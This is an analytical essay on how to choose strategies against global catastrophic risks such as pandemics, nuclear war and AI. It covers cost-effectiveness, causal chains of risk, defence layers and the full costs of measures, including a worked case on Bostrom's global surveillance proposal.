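# Choosing strategies against catastrophic risks by their effect and their total cost

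## The problem: many risks, many proposals, limited means

Global catastrophic risks are threats that could seriously damage human civilisation as a whole. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, researchers and private donors have proposed many ways of reducing these risks, including arms treaties, food stockpiles, safer technology and outright bans. Nobody can carry out all of these proposals, so somebody has to choose among them. They compete for the same money and political attention, some would interfere with each other, and a few would do so much harm that no society would accept them.

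Choosing among strategies against catastrophic risks is hard partly because the many proposals are poorly organized. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, gathered around 100 proposals, some of them from internet forums, and complained that they lacked a structure to help readers choose among them. Funding is also limited. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and billions on making AI more capable. Research on catastrophic risk has grown from about 10 studies published in 2010 to about 150 in 2023, but according to the same article, most benefit-cost analyses in the field still consider one risk at a time. Such an analysis can show that asteroid defence is worth its price, but not whether the same money would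 do more against pandemics.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A pandemic that wrecked the world economy for a generation would meet the first definition, but it would meet the second only if it killed everyone. The same part of the code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on these risks every ten years, so comparing them is already a government duty as well as an academic interest.

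Researchers have tried to define the threshold more exactly, without much agreement. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, list several attempts. One author put it at the death of a quarter of humanity; another pair put it between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $1 billion and $1 trillion in damage. Baum and Barrett call such thresholds arbitrary. They judge a catastrophe by its effect on the long-run course of civilisation, and above all by whether the survivors recover. A catastrophe that kills 99% of people and leaves the rest unable to rebuild could be a loss comparable to extinction.

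The narrow meaning of existential risk has a similar weakness. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, so only *premature* extinction can be the concern. She adds that several outcomes without extinction look about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never regains advanced technology, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves therefore considers a wider definition covering any event roughly as bad as premature extinction, though she allows that people with different ethical views disagree about how bad extinction would be. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the value-based definitions that dominate the field because these rest on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that, they argue, most people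 do not share.

This dispute over definitions affects which strategies are chosen. A measure that makes permanent dictatorship less likely scores zero if only extinction counts, but may score very highly under the wider definition. Anyone comparing strategies needs to decide first which outcomes count, and then keep to that list. Global catastrophe is the safer default because it includes both extinction and disasters that fall short of it.

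### The terms of the choice

A *mitigation strategy* is a course of action meant to lower the probability of a catastrophe, as deflecting an asteroid does, or its severity, as stockpiling food does. Barrett (2017) explains in *Value of GCR Information* that an event becomes a global catastrophe only when its consequences pass some threshold, so a stockpile that keeps the consequences of an impact below that threshold also reduces the probability of global catastrophe. Very different measures can therefore be compared by how much they reduce that probability.

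*Effectiveness* is how much a strategy would lower the total risk if someone carried it out, counting any risks it raises. For example, an AI system far more intelligent than any human might help prevent other catastrophes if its goals were safe, but would itself cause one if they were not. Its effectiveness is the net of these two effects, which Baum and Barrett warn could be negative, depending on how the analyst estimates each.

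The *total cost* of a strategy is everything given up because of it: money, benefits, liberties, lives and other strategies. A moratorium on a branch of biology might cost a government very little money, but its total cost includes the medicines that nobody develops because of it.

A *hard constraint* is a limit that a strategy must stay within, whatever its other merits. A rule against deliberate killing is an obvious candidate, and it excludes depopulation, which Turchin includes in his collection as a bad idea. A *dominated strategy* is one for which another exists that does at least as much for less, or more for the same cost. If two stockpiles would feed the same number of people for the same time and one costs twice as much, the more expensive one is dominated, and we can reject it without deciding what a human life is worth.

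### Two forms of the problem

Let A stand for a set of strategies, P(A) for the probability of global catastrophe over some period if people carry out that set, and C(A) for its total cost. The problem then usually takes one of two forms. In the first, the decision maker fixes a risk target T and looks for the cheapest way to meet it:

minimise C(A), subject to P(A) ≤ T

In the second, the decision maker fixes a budget B and looks for the largest reduction in risk that it will buy:

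minimise P(A), subject to C(A) ≤ B

In both forms, every strategy in A must also satisfy the hard constraints. A regulator with a safety standard faces the first form, and a foundation with an endowment faces the second. Baum and Barrett identify the budget form as a knapsack problem, a standard problem in operations research: choosing the most valuable combination of items that fits in a bag of limited size.

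An example with invented figures shows how the two forms can differ. Suppose the probability of global catastrophe this century is 10%, and four strategies are available whose effects add together.

| Strategy | Cut in probability (percentage points) | Total cost (units) |
|---|---|---|
| K | 3.0 | 6 |
| L | 2.4 | 5 |
| M | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| N | 2.0 | 6 |

We can rule out N, because K reduces the probability more for the same cost. If the target is 7%, the best choice is K alone, which costs 6 units. If the budget is 10 units, the best choice is L and M together, which bring the probability down to 5.3%. This choice leaves out K, even though K gives the most reduction per unit of cost of any strategy in the table.

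Barrett describes a popular shortcut, which is to take the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, and so on until a budget or a target is reached. With the 10-unit budget, following this rule means choosing K, which leaves 4 units, too little to fund another measure. This is not an error in Barrett's calculations, because he sets budget limits aside in them. The rule works well when each measure is small relative to the budget or can be funded at any size, but it is unreliable for a few large, indivisible projects, and many proposals against catastrophe are of this kind.

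The ratio behind the shortcut is still useful. Baum and Barrett write the cost-effectiveness of an action a as

(P₀ − P(a)) × X / C(a)

where P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action and X is the severity of the catastrophe. Because X is the same for every action, it drops out of any comparison between two of them, and the analyst can rank actions without putting a figure on the end of civilisation. The convenience has a price, which Baum and Barrett acknowledge: the formula treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, so a collapse followed by recovery weighs as much as extinction.

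Neither form specifies the decision maker. Turchin concedes that no agent exists to carry out his own plan, because humanity as a whole does not act as a single agent. Baum (2015), in *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?*, concludes that the best action varies from person to person because people differ in abilities and opportunities. A health ministry and a private donor could apply the same method to the same risks and rightly choose different sets of strategies.

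### Why effectiveness alone cannot choose

If we ignore costs because the stakes are high and choose whatever reduces the risk most, we will tend to choose drastic measures. A worldwide ban on all electrical devices is an extreme example. AI cannot run without them, so a ban that held would prevent an AI catastrophe, but it would also end nearly everything else that runs on electricity.

Including cost in the problem does not automatically rule out proposals like this. In the target form, a strict enough target may leave the ruinous measure as the only one that qualifies, so it will be selected even when the aim is to minimize cost. In the budget form, the result depends on what the budget covers. Most budgets limit only spending, so a prohibition that costs the government little can fit within the budget even if everyone else bears heavy losses. A sound selection therefore has to count total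 cost rather than expenditure alone, and limit the cost it accepts for a given reduction in risk.

Hard constraints are needed separately to rule out some acts regardless of their benefit. Expected-value reasoning, which weighs each outcome by its probability, can justify any act if the benefit is large enough, and the estimated benefit of reducing a catastrophic risk is nearly always enormous. Baum and Barrett note that many people reject this reasoning, including those whose ethics forbid certain kinds of act outright. A selection method that ignores these objections will produce recommendations that much of the public considers unacceptable.

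The opposite mistake is to put the money where the danger is greatest. Baum and Barrett caution that large risks do not necessarily offer the best opportunities. The available actions may do little to reduce them, or cost too much for the reduction they achieve.

### General and specific strategies

Turchin calls strategies that act on many risks general, or top-down, and gives survival bunkers and the relinquishment of dangerous technologies as examples. Strategies that act on one risk, such as flu vaccine stockpiles and asteroid deflection, are specific. In his view, general strategies may help against risks nobody has yet identified, an advantage no list of specific ones can match. With specific measures, we can never be sure that we have covered every danger, or covered each in the right proportion.

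In practice the distinction is a matter of degree. Protecting the electricity grid against solar storms also protects it against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, but does little else. Cleaner energy and agriculture reduce several environmental risks at once. Spare capacity in supply chains helps in almost any disaster that stops factories or shipping. Baum and Barrett rate societal resilience, the ability to keep functioning through a disaster or recover afterwards, as the broadest strategy, since it helps against every global catastrophe except those that kill everyone at the outset. Those exceptions include a hostile superintelligence, so even a very general strategy can miss a risk that many people consider among the largest.

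Looking at one risk at a time undervalues general strategies, and the arithmetic shows by how much. If the risks are independent, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Barrett gives the probability that at least one of them ends in catastrophe as

p(total) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Three risks of 5%, 3% and 2% (again invented figures) together come to 9.7%. A specific strategy that halves the 3% risk brings the total down to 8.3%. A general strategy that cuts each of the three by only a fifth brings it down to 7.8%. If the two strategies cost the same, an analyst who studied only the 3% risk would choose the specific one, because it halves that risk instead of cutting it by a fifth, even though the general one reduces the total more. Baum and Barrett add another reason to favor general strategies: when an action reduces two risks, it matters less which of them is larger, and this is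 often unknown.

The simple formula assumes that the risks are independent. Barrett mentions that one disaster can cause another or make society less able to withstand it, and the formula then gives the wrong total.

### The order of work

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue for more research on strategy in this field. They warn that people who skip it end up acting on unexamined assumptions, such as that the best way to address any important problem is to persuade somebody influential. Some of these actions may do harm that is hard to reverse. Baum's institute planned its own comparison in three stages: analyse the risks, evaluate the actions, then compare those actions with what others are already doing. A fuller sequence has six steps.

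1. Map each risk. Set out its causal chain, the sequence of steps that must all happen for the risk to end in catastrophe, and look for the step where a given proportional cut in probability costs least.
2. Count the costs of each strategy that acts on the chain, including those that appear in nobody's accounts.
3. Set a ceiling on what a reduction in risk is worth. This is less settled than one might hope. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that when the economist Charles Jones ran 10 million simulations, optimal spending on AI risk came to slightly more than 8% of gross domestic product, yet in about a third of the scenarios it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked.
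4. Screen out strategies that break a hard constraint, exceed the ceiling or are dominated.
5. Combine the survivors into a set, with attention to overlaps and conflicts, and to additionality, the part of a strategy's effect that would not have happened anyway.
6. Check whether the set still looks right when the estimates change. Baum expects to go back and forth between the stages as missing pieces turn up, and a surprise at this point may well send the analyst back to the map.

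## Finding the weak points of each risk

Mapping a risk begins with drawing its causal chain. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, points out in a guide to causal diagrams that "Bioengineering could lead to extinction" is too short a chain to be useful. Adding a pathogen and a pandemic in the middle helps a little, but a pathogen won't necessarily cause a pandemic, and a pandemic won't necessarily kill everyone. The chain could stop by itself at either point, or somebody might be able to stop it.

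The group's general chain for risky technologies has six steps. Somebody develops dangerous information, the information spreads, somebody uses it, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and the collapse ends in extinction or never reverses. Writing out all the steps reveals options that are easy to miss in a shorter version. For instance, if a line of research is hard to stop, it may still be possible to change what scientists publish about it.

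BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, sketches a more detailed chain for AI-assisted terrorism. A radicalised person finds an AI system that is able and willing to help, plans an attack with it, gathers materials, builds a weapon and releases it, and the resulting pandemic grows. In its planning notes, BlueDot proposes listing the possible interventions at each step, then looking for the smallest set that would significantly reduce all the risks.

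No rule fixes the number of steps. It makes sense to split a step when different measures act on its parts, and otherwise to leave it whole. For an engineered pandemic, four steps are enough to show the method:

1. **Capacity:** a group gains the capacity to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
2. **Release:** the group makes the pathogen and releases it on purpose.
3. **Global spread:** the outbreak outruns the efforts to contain it and becomes a global catastrophe.
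4. **Extinction:** the disease kills everyone, or the survivors never recover and eventually die out.

If p₁ is the probability of capacity, p₂ the probability of release and so on, the probability of the whole chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each factor must be the probability that its step happens *given that all the earlier ones have*. For release, this is the probability that a group that already has the capacity will use it, not the probability that a typical laboratory will attack anyone.

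### The three defence layers

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort the ways of stopping a catastrophe into three defence layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global once it has started, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

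p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. In the pandemic example, capacity and release together make up c, global spread is g and extinction is e. The boundaries are loose, and one measure can serve several layers. A well-stocked refuge, for example, may prevent a collapse and also help people rebuild after one.

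The layers are useful because risks get through them in different ways. An asteroid large enough to darken the sky does worldwide damage at once, so nobody can respond while the damage is still small. An epidemic grows through many small steps, so people have many chances to interrupt it, and acting early helps much more than acting late. In a nuclear war, a few people in a chain of command can cause enormous damage in one step. This leaves few opportunities to intervene, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that blocking even one such step would have a large effect.

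Resilience also varies from risk to risk. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large eruptions and several other disasters, and finds none resilient to all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would depend on continued trade and cooperation. Humanity already has some protection that nobody planned. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument that new disaster shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already give humanity some chance of surviving.

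### Rough numbers for a pandemic

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calculated a product of this kind for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They started from an earlier estimate that accidents in such research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the research. This gave a chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe, which put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1.6 to 80 in 100 million a year.

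Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary and intend it as a very conservative guess. This last step is probably hard, because a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade every countermeasure. But disease has wiped out some animal species, including a rat on Christmas Island, and the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population after contact with European diseases.

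Other estimates put the last step much higher. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports a survey that gave an engineered pandemic before 2100 a 10% chance of killing more than a billion people and a 2% chance of causing extinction. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests a probability of about 0.2 for the last step, 2,000 times what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Part of the gap arises because the 0.2 applies to pandemics that have already killed more than a billion people, which are far worse than most global pandemics. The survey was also informal. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, concludes that it is unclear how plausible pandemics are as a cause of extinction, although it considers efforts to prevent them strongly justified.

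This disagreement doesn't change how the earlier steps compare when we look for weak points, because halving any one of them halves the whole product whether the last step is 0.2 or 0.0001. The last step matters a great deal when we decide how much to spend on pandemics in total, or how to divide money between pandemics and other risks.

### The cheapest step to halve

If the four steps had probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of the whole chain would be their product, 0.02. These probabilities are invented. The one for extinction is higher than even the survey implies, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

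| Step | Probability | P after halving this step | P after cutting this step by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.0188 |
| Release | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0180 |
| Global spread | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| Extinction | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0180 |

Halving the probability of any step halves P, so the weak point is the step whose probability costs the least to halve. This may or may not be the least likely step. If it cost 5 units to halve the chance of release and 20 units to halve the chance of global spread, release would be the better target, even though it is five times as likely as global spread.

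A cut of a fixed size, by contrast, reduces P more at an unlikely step. Taking 0.05 off global spread halves it, while taking 0.05 off capacity removes only a sixteenth of it, so the first cut reduces P eight times as much. Analysts who record the effects of measures in percentage points should account for this, and for the fact that a percentage point may be much harder to obtain at an unlikely step. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing relative changes instead, by asking which factor we can halve the most times.

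Logarithms make this easier to keep track of, because they turn the product into a sum:

log₂ P = log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ

Each halving takes 1 off the total, wherever it happens. A vaccine programme that cut global spread from 0.1 to 0.025 would count as two halvings, and so would a treaty that cut release from 0.5 to 0.125. We can then compare them by their cost per halving.

Halving the probability of a step is often expensive when that probability is close to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid that has already struck. A global catastrophe is then very likely, and it is unclear what anyone could do to prevent it. They would spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids beforehand, and on securing food production for afterwards.

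### One step or many

In *Every point of intervention*, an essay about extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the blogger tsvibt (2025) argues for acting along the whole chain. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The essay assumes that AGI will kill everyone by default, which many people dispute, but its argument about chains does not depend on that assumption. It compares the strategy to a full-court press in basketball, where defenders challenge their opponents over the whole court instead of waiting near their own basket. The press takes more effort and leaves fewer defenders near the basket, but gives the opponents more chances to make a mistake.

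The essay's example is a disaster that requires five events, each with a probability of 0.9. If these are conditional probabilities, the disaster has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Lowering all five probabilities to 0.8 would reduce the disaster's probability to about 0.33, and so would lowering just one of them to 0.5.

So a small cut in the probability of each of the five events can match a large cut in the probability of one. But the large cut is 0.4, while the five small ones add up to 0.5. If every cut of 0.1 cost the same, concentrating on one event would be cheaper, and its advantage would grow with the size of the total cut. A cut of 0.9 to one event would reduce the probability of disaster to zero. Spread evenly over the five events, the same cut would leave each with a probability of 0.72 and the disaster with a probability of 0.19.

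The case for spreading effort across steps therefore depends on costs that rise as we lower the probability of any one step. tsvibt gives a good reason to expect this. Each event can usually come about in several ways, some easy to block and others hard. For instance, several funders might support a research group, and several groups might reach the same goal. Blocking the easy ways lowers the event's probability a little at low cost, but lowering it further costs much more. As long as the whole chain remains likely, a small cut of a given size is worth about the same at any step, so it makes sense to make the low-cost cuts at whichever steps offer them.

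Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from diminishing returns. After the easy improvements in one layer, another layer becomes equally good value. They add that spreading the money across layers tends to be best only if we can spend a relatively large amount in total. To illustrate with invented costs, suppose the first halving of the risk costs 2 units in prevention, 3 in response and 5 in resilience, and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the last. With 2 units, we can afford one halving, in prevention. With 20 units, we can afford two halvings in prevention, two in response and one in resilience, which divides the risk by 32. If we spent only on prevention, we could afford just three halvings, which would divide the risk by 8.

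Concentrating on one step is better when the budget is small, or when that step stays cheap to reduce while the others do not. The second condition is most likely to hold at a real bottleneck, such as a single facility or material that every version of the disaster requires. *Every point of intervention* admits that its outlook is little help in setting priorities. It advises looking for neglected steps, and it defends efforts to interest the French government in AGI risk, although people in policy tend to see the United States and China as the players that matter. This advice is sensible for somebody deciding where to add effort in an already busy field, but less useful to a funder who can afford only one project.

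### More than one route

A single chain leaves out other ways of reaching the same catastrophe. Convergence Analysis points out that the scientists who develop a pathogen could release it themselves, and measures against the spread of information would not stop them. A pathogen could also escape from the laboratory by accident. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists that follows guidance from the World Health Organization, separates accidental release, deliberate misuse and the publication of dangerous information because they require different safeguards.

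We can add accidents to the pandemic example. Suppose that a group with the capacity to make the pathogen has a 0.5 chance of releasing it on purpose, as before, and separately a 0.2 chance of letting it escape. The chance that it gets out by at least one route is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.2), or 0.6. The full calculation is then

P = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.024

The second route adds only a fifth to the total, but it makes measures against deliberate release less effective. Halving deliberate release used to halve P, and now it cuts P by a third, from 0.024 to 0.016. Even if we prevented deliberate release completely, accidents would keep P at 0.008. Halving capacity, global spread or extinction still halves P, because both routes pass through those steps.

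Steps that several routes share are therefore good places to look for a weak point. The Center for AI Safety's *Biosecurity and AI* recommends better ventilation, air filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light, which all make it harder for a respiratory virus to spread between people. These measures would work the same way against an attack, an accident or a natural outbreak. They would also reduce ordinary infections such as flu, RSV and COVID-19, which together kill over half a million people a year.

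A route can also get many attempts. Animal-health researchers deal with this routinely. To estimate the risk of importing the disease brucellosis from Ethiopia into Germany with sheep and goats, *Quantitative Assessment of the Risk of Introduction of Brucellosis From Ethiopia* multiplies the probabilities along a chain of six steps to get P for one animal, then uses

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

for the chance of at least one infected animal among n. The same formula applies to years of risky research. At Millett and Snyder-Beattie's upper estimate of 0.8% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in 50 years would be about 33%, assuming that the yearly risk stayed constant and each year was independent of the others. At their lower estimate it would be 0.8%.

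### Adversaries who change route

Unlike an asteroid, a terrorist can change plans in response to our defences. Suppose an attacker can choose between two methods, one with a 0.5 chance of success and the other with a 0.4 chance. If we halve the first method's chance of success, the attacker switches to the second, and the overall chance falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. Any further spending against the first method is wasted until we also make the second less likely to succeed.

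For this reason, a safeguard at one step can be less effective than it seems, and two safeguards at different steps may be more valuable together than separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safety rules, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

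Those two safeguards would restrict different things an attacker needs, advice and materials. Someone who got around an AI model's protections would still have to order the materials. The numbers are only forecasts, though, and the epidemic they describe falls well short of a global catastrophe. The participants also underestimated how fast AI was advancing. Most had expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

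A large change at one step can produce a smaller change in the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial of whether access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills. Forecasters predicted that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If all the risk came from a single chain of steps, making one step five times as likely would make the outcome five times as likely. The forecasters may have been thinking of other routes, such as accidents and state programmes, which do not depend on the skills of novices. For example, if a quarter of the risk depended on those skills, multiplying that quarter by five would double the total. They may also have doubted that success in a trial carries over to a real attack.

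### Steps that fail together

Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer if we forget that they are conditional. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive and gave him a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Yudkowsky explains, in a passage quoted in jefftk's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), that at each stage we have to imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so he has a better chance of surviving the next one.

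In a pandemic, too, the chance of containing an average outbreak is a poor guide to the chance of containing one that follows a deliberate release, because the attacker may have designed the pathogen to defeat the response. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the Soviet weapons programme developed agents that resisted treatment and were harder to diagnose. Multiplying the probability of an attack by a figure for global spread taken from natural outbreaks would therefore underestimate the danger.

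Splitting a chain into too many steps can have a similar effect. Many people are reluctant to give any single step a probability above 0.8, and ten steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.11. This low result may reflect the analyst's caution at each step more than any real obstacle.

Defences can also fail for a shared reason. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that we cannot work out the combined effect of several barriers simply by counting them. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that two barriers fail independently, and let q꜀ be the probability that some common cause defeats both. The probability that both fail is then

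P(both fail) = q꜀ + (1 − q꜀) × q₁ × q₂

If two barriers each fail with a probability of 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01. If a common cause with a probability of 0.05 can also disable both, that figure rises to about 0.06, six times as high. The common cause is then the weak point, because halving its probability would reduce the total by about 42%, while halving the failure rate of one barrier would reduce it by only 8%.

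*Every point of intervention* suggests that if two steps tend to succeed or fail together, this is a sign of an underlying cause to act on. For example, two research groups might both continue dangerous work because the same funder pays them, and approaching the funder may be easier than persuading each group separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly describe underlying risk factors, which are conditions that weaken several defence layers without threatening extinction by themselves. Their examples include regional wars, which can damage the international cooperation that many defences rely on.

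They also describe how one disaster can disable the protection against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on the runway of an airport crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion had made it impossible to keep taxiing planes off the runway. A response to one disaster can also weaken other protections. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow the spread but delay research on a treatment.

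An attacker's strength is another common cause. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a series of steps, where a group's chance of passing each one rises with its power. There are many weak groups and a few strong ones. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what a group can do. A new safeguard at an easy step may therefore achieve very little, because most of the weak groups it stops would have failed later anyway, and the strong ones will get past it.

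*Who Should We Fear More* finds that when an attack requires many steps, the most likely attacker is a powerful one, even though weak groups are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak groups can quickly become the more likely attackers. New technology could remove several obstacles at once. NTI's *Risky Business*, a survey of trends in AI and biology, predicts that automated laboratories will reduce the need for years of hands-on training. Such laboratories may also run experiments without people who could notice and report harmful work. Treating skills and secrecy as independent obstacles would therefore understate the risk, because one change could make both easier to obtain.

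### Weak defences and weak points

A weak point of a risk is a step where we can reduce the risk cheaply. It is not necessarily a step where our defences are weak, meaning one that the risk is very likely to get through. People often propose to spend money where defences are worst, which can be a mistake. For example, our defences against global damage after a large asteroid impact are extremely weak, but hardly anything would improve them, so the money does more good elsewhere.

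A defence that already works well may still be a weak point of the risk. If screening stops 90% of dangerous orders for synthetic DNA and a small change in the rules would raise that to 95%, the change would halve the number that get through. Halving what gets through a step where the defences stop only 20% would mean raising that figure to 60%, which could be far more difficult, even though an inspector looking for the biggest gap would probably choose that step.

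A weak defence is also a weak point of the risk when the defence is poor because nobody has tried to improve it. The first improvements may then be cheap. But if the obstacle is physical, as with the asteroid, more money may change very little, so it helps to ask why a defence is weak before deciding to strengthen it.

The weak point can also depend on who the attacker is. Montague (2023), in a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, argues that the best approach to high-consequence biological weapons is to gather intelligence, because developing one takes a research programme large enough for outsiders to detect. This would make the capacity step a weak point for as long as such weapons require large programmes. If automation allowed a small group to do the same work in one room, outsiders would have much less to detect, and the cheapest place to intervene might move to the supply of materials or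 the spread of the disease.

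## Counting everything a strategy costs

We cannot find the weak point of a risk without knowing what each measure costs, and a budget records only what one organisation pays.

The total cost of a strategy has eight main parts. Few strategies involve all eight, but each is worth checking because costs that fall on other people are easy to forget.

| Cost | Example | Who mainly bears it | How long it lasts |
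|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Asteroid detection | Taxpayers | While the programme runs |
| Forgone benefits | Export controls on AI chips | Would-be users and the people they serve | While the controls last, and longer if research falls behind |
| Enforcement | Inspection of AI data centres | Governments and the companies they inspect | As long as the rule, often at a rising price |
| Lost liberty and privacy | Monitoring of personal computers | Everyone under monitoring | As long as the monitoring, or as long as the records survive |
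| Lives lost in carrying it out | Mass vaccination | A few of the people vaccinated | Permanently |
| Political effort | Nuclear disarmament | Campaigners, diplomats and governments | Often decades, mostly before any benefit |
| Other strategies displaced | Early use of chip controls | People whom the other strategy would have protected | Until someone carries it out, if anyone does |
| Collateral risk | Geoengineering | Everyone, including future generations | While the strategy continues, or permanently if the catastrophe happens |

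Direct spending is the easiest cost to find. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), by AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies AI, takes its figure for asteroid defence from a 2010 report. Tracking 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across and launching a test deflection would cost $250 million a year for a little under a decade, and less after that.

Forgone benefits are harder to see. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law and AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that such limits hold back medical research and climate modelling just as much as weapons development. Patients who miss out on a treatment as a result will probably never know, so they won't complain.

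A rule also needs someone to check that people obey it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres, but will more likely have to watch far more computing equipment, especially as time passes. The method they choose affects how much privacy people lose. Security cameras in a data centre are much less invasive than re-running part of a company's computations, and monitoring consumer hardware could infringe ordinary owners' rights. Heavy fines are a poor substitute for inspection because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity.

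Some strategies kill people even when they work. The live vaccine that eradicated smallpox killed a small number of those who received it. Enforcing a ban can also kill. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments try to confiscate the materials and end up using paid informers, police raids on homes and executions on the spot. The thought experiment shows why a ban on common materials is likely to restrict liberty more and kill more people than a ban on rare ones.

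Political effort counts toward a strategy's total cost because governments can pursue only a few difficult agreements at a time. Somebody has to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate the terms and set up the institutions. Bostrom adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Several decades of work on nuclear disarmament have produced only limited results.

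Using a strategy can also displace other strategies or make later uses of the same one less effective. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that export controls encourage buyers to invest in alternatives and researchers to manage with fewer chips. They suggest that the efficiency of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models may be an unintended result of the controls. A government that uses the controls early may therefore find them less effective when it needs them more.

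Finally, collateral risk is the chance that the strategy itself causes or worsens a catastrophe. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming, could do this if governments managed it badly or started before they understood its effects.

### Global surveillance as a worked case

Bostrom uses the home-made bomb to introduce the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at stopping dangerous acts in advance and at cooperating with each other. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

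The case for surveillance is clearest if individuals could easily make a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers, so police who stopped 99% of them would still miss more than 80.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what might stop nearly all of them. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they arrive, and officers would review anything suspicious and could then question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He suggests that the system might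 even save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

Global surveillance would seem affordable, perhaps even free, if we looked only at the budget, because the budget leaves out the privacy that everyone would lose, nearly all the time, for as long as the system ran. The budget of $140 a year is about 38 cents a day, so the loss of privacy alone would exceed it if the average person would pay more than 38 cents a day to be rid of the tag. People might also become more guarded and conventional if they believed that everything they said was recorded. Anyone with unpopular beliefs or an unusual way of life would lose the protection of anonymity.

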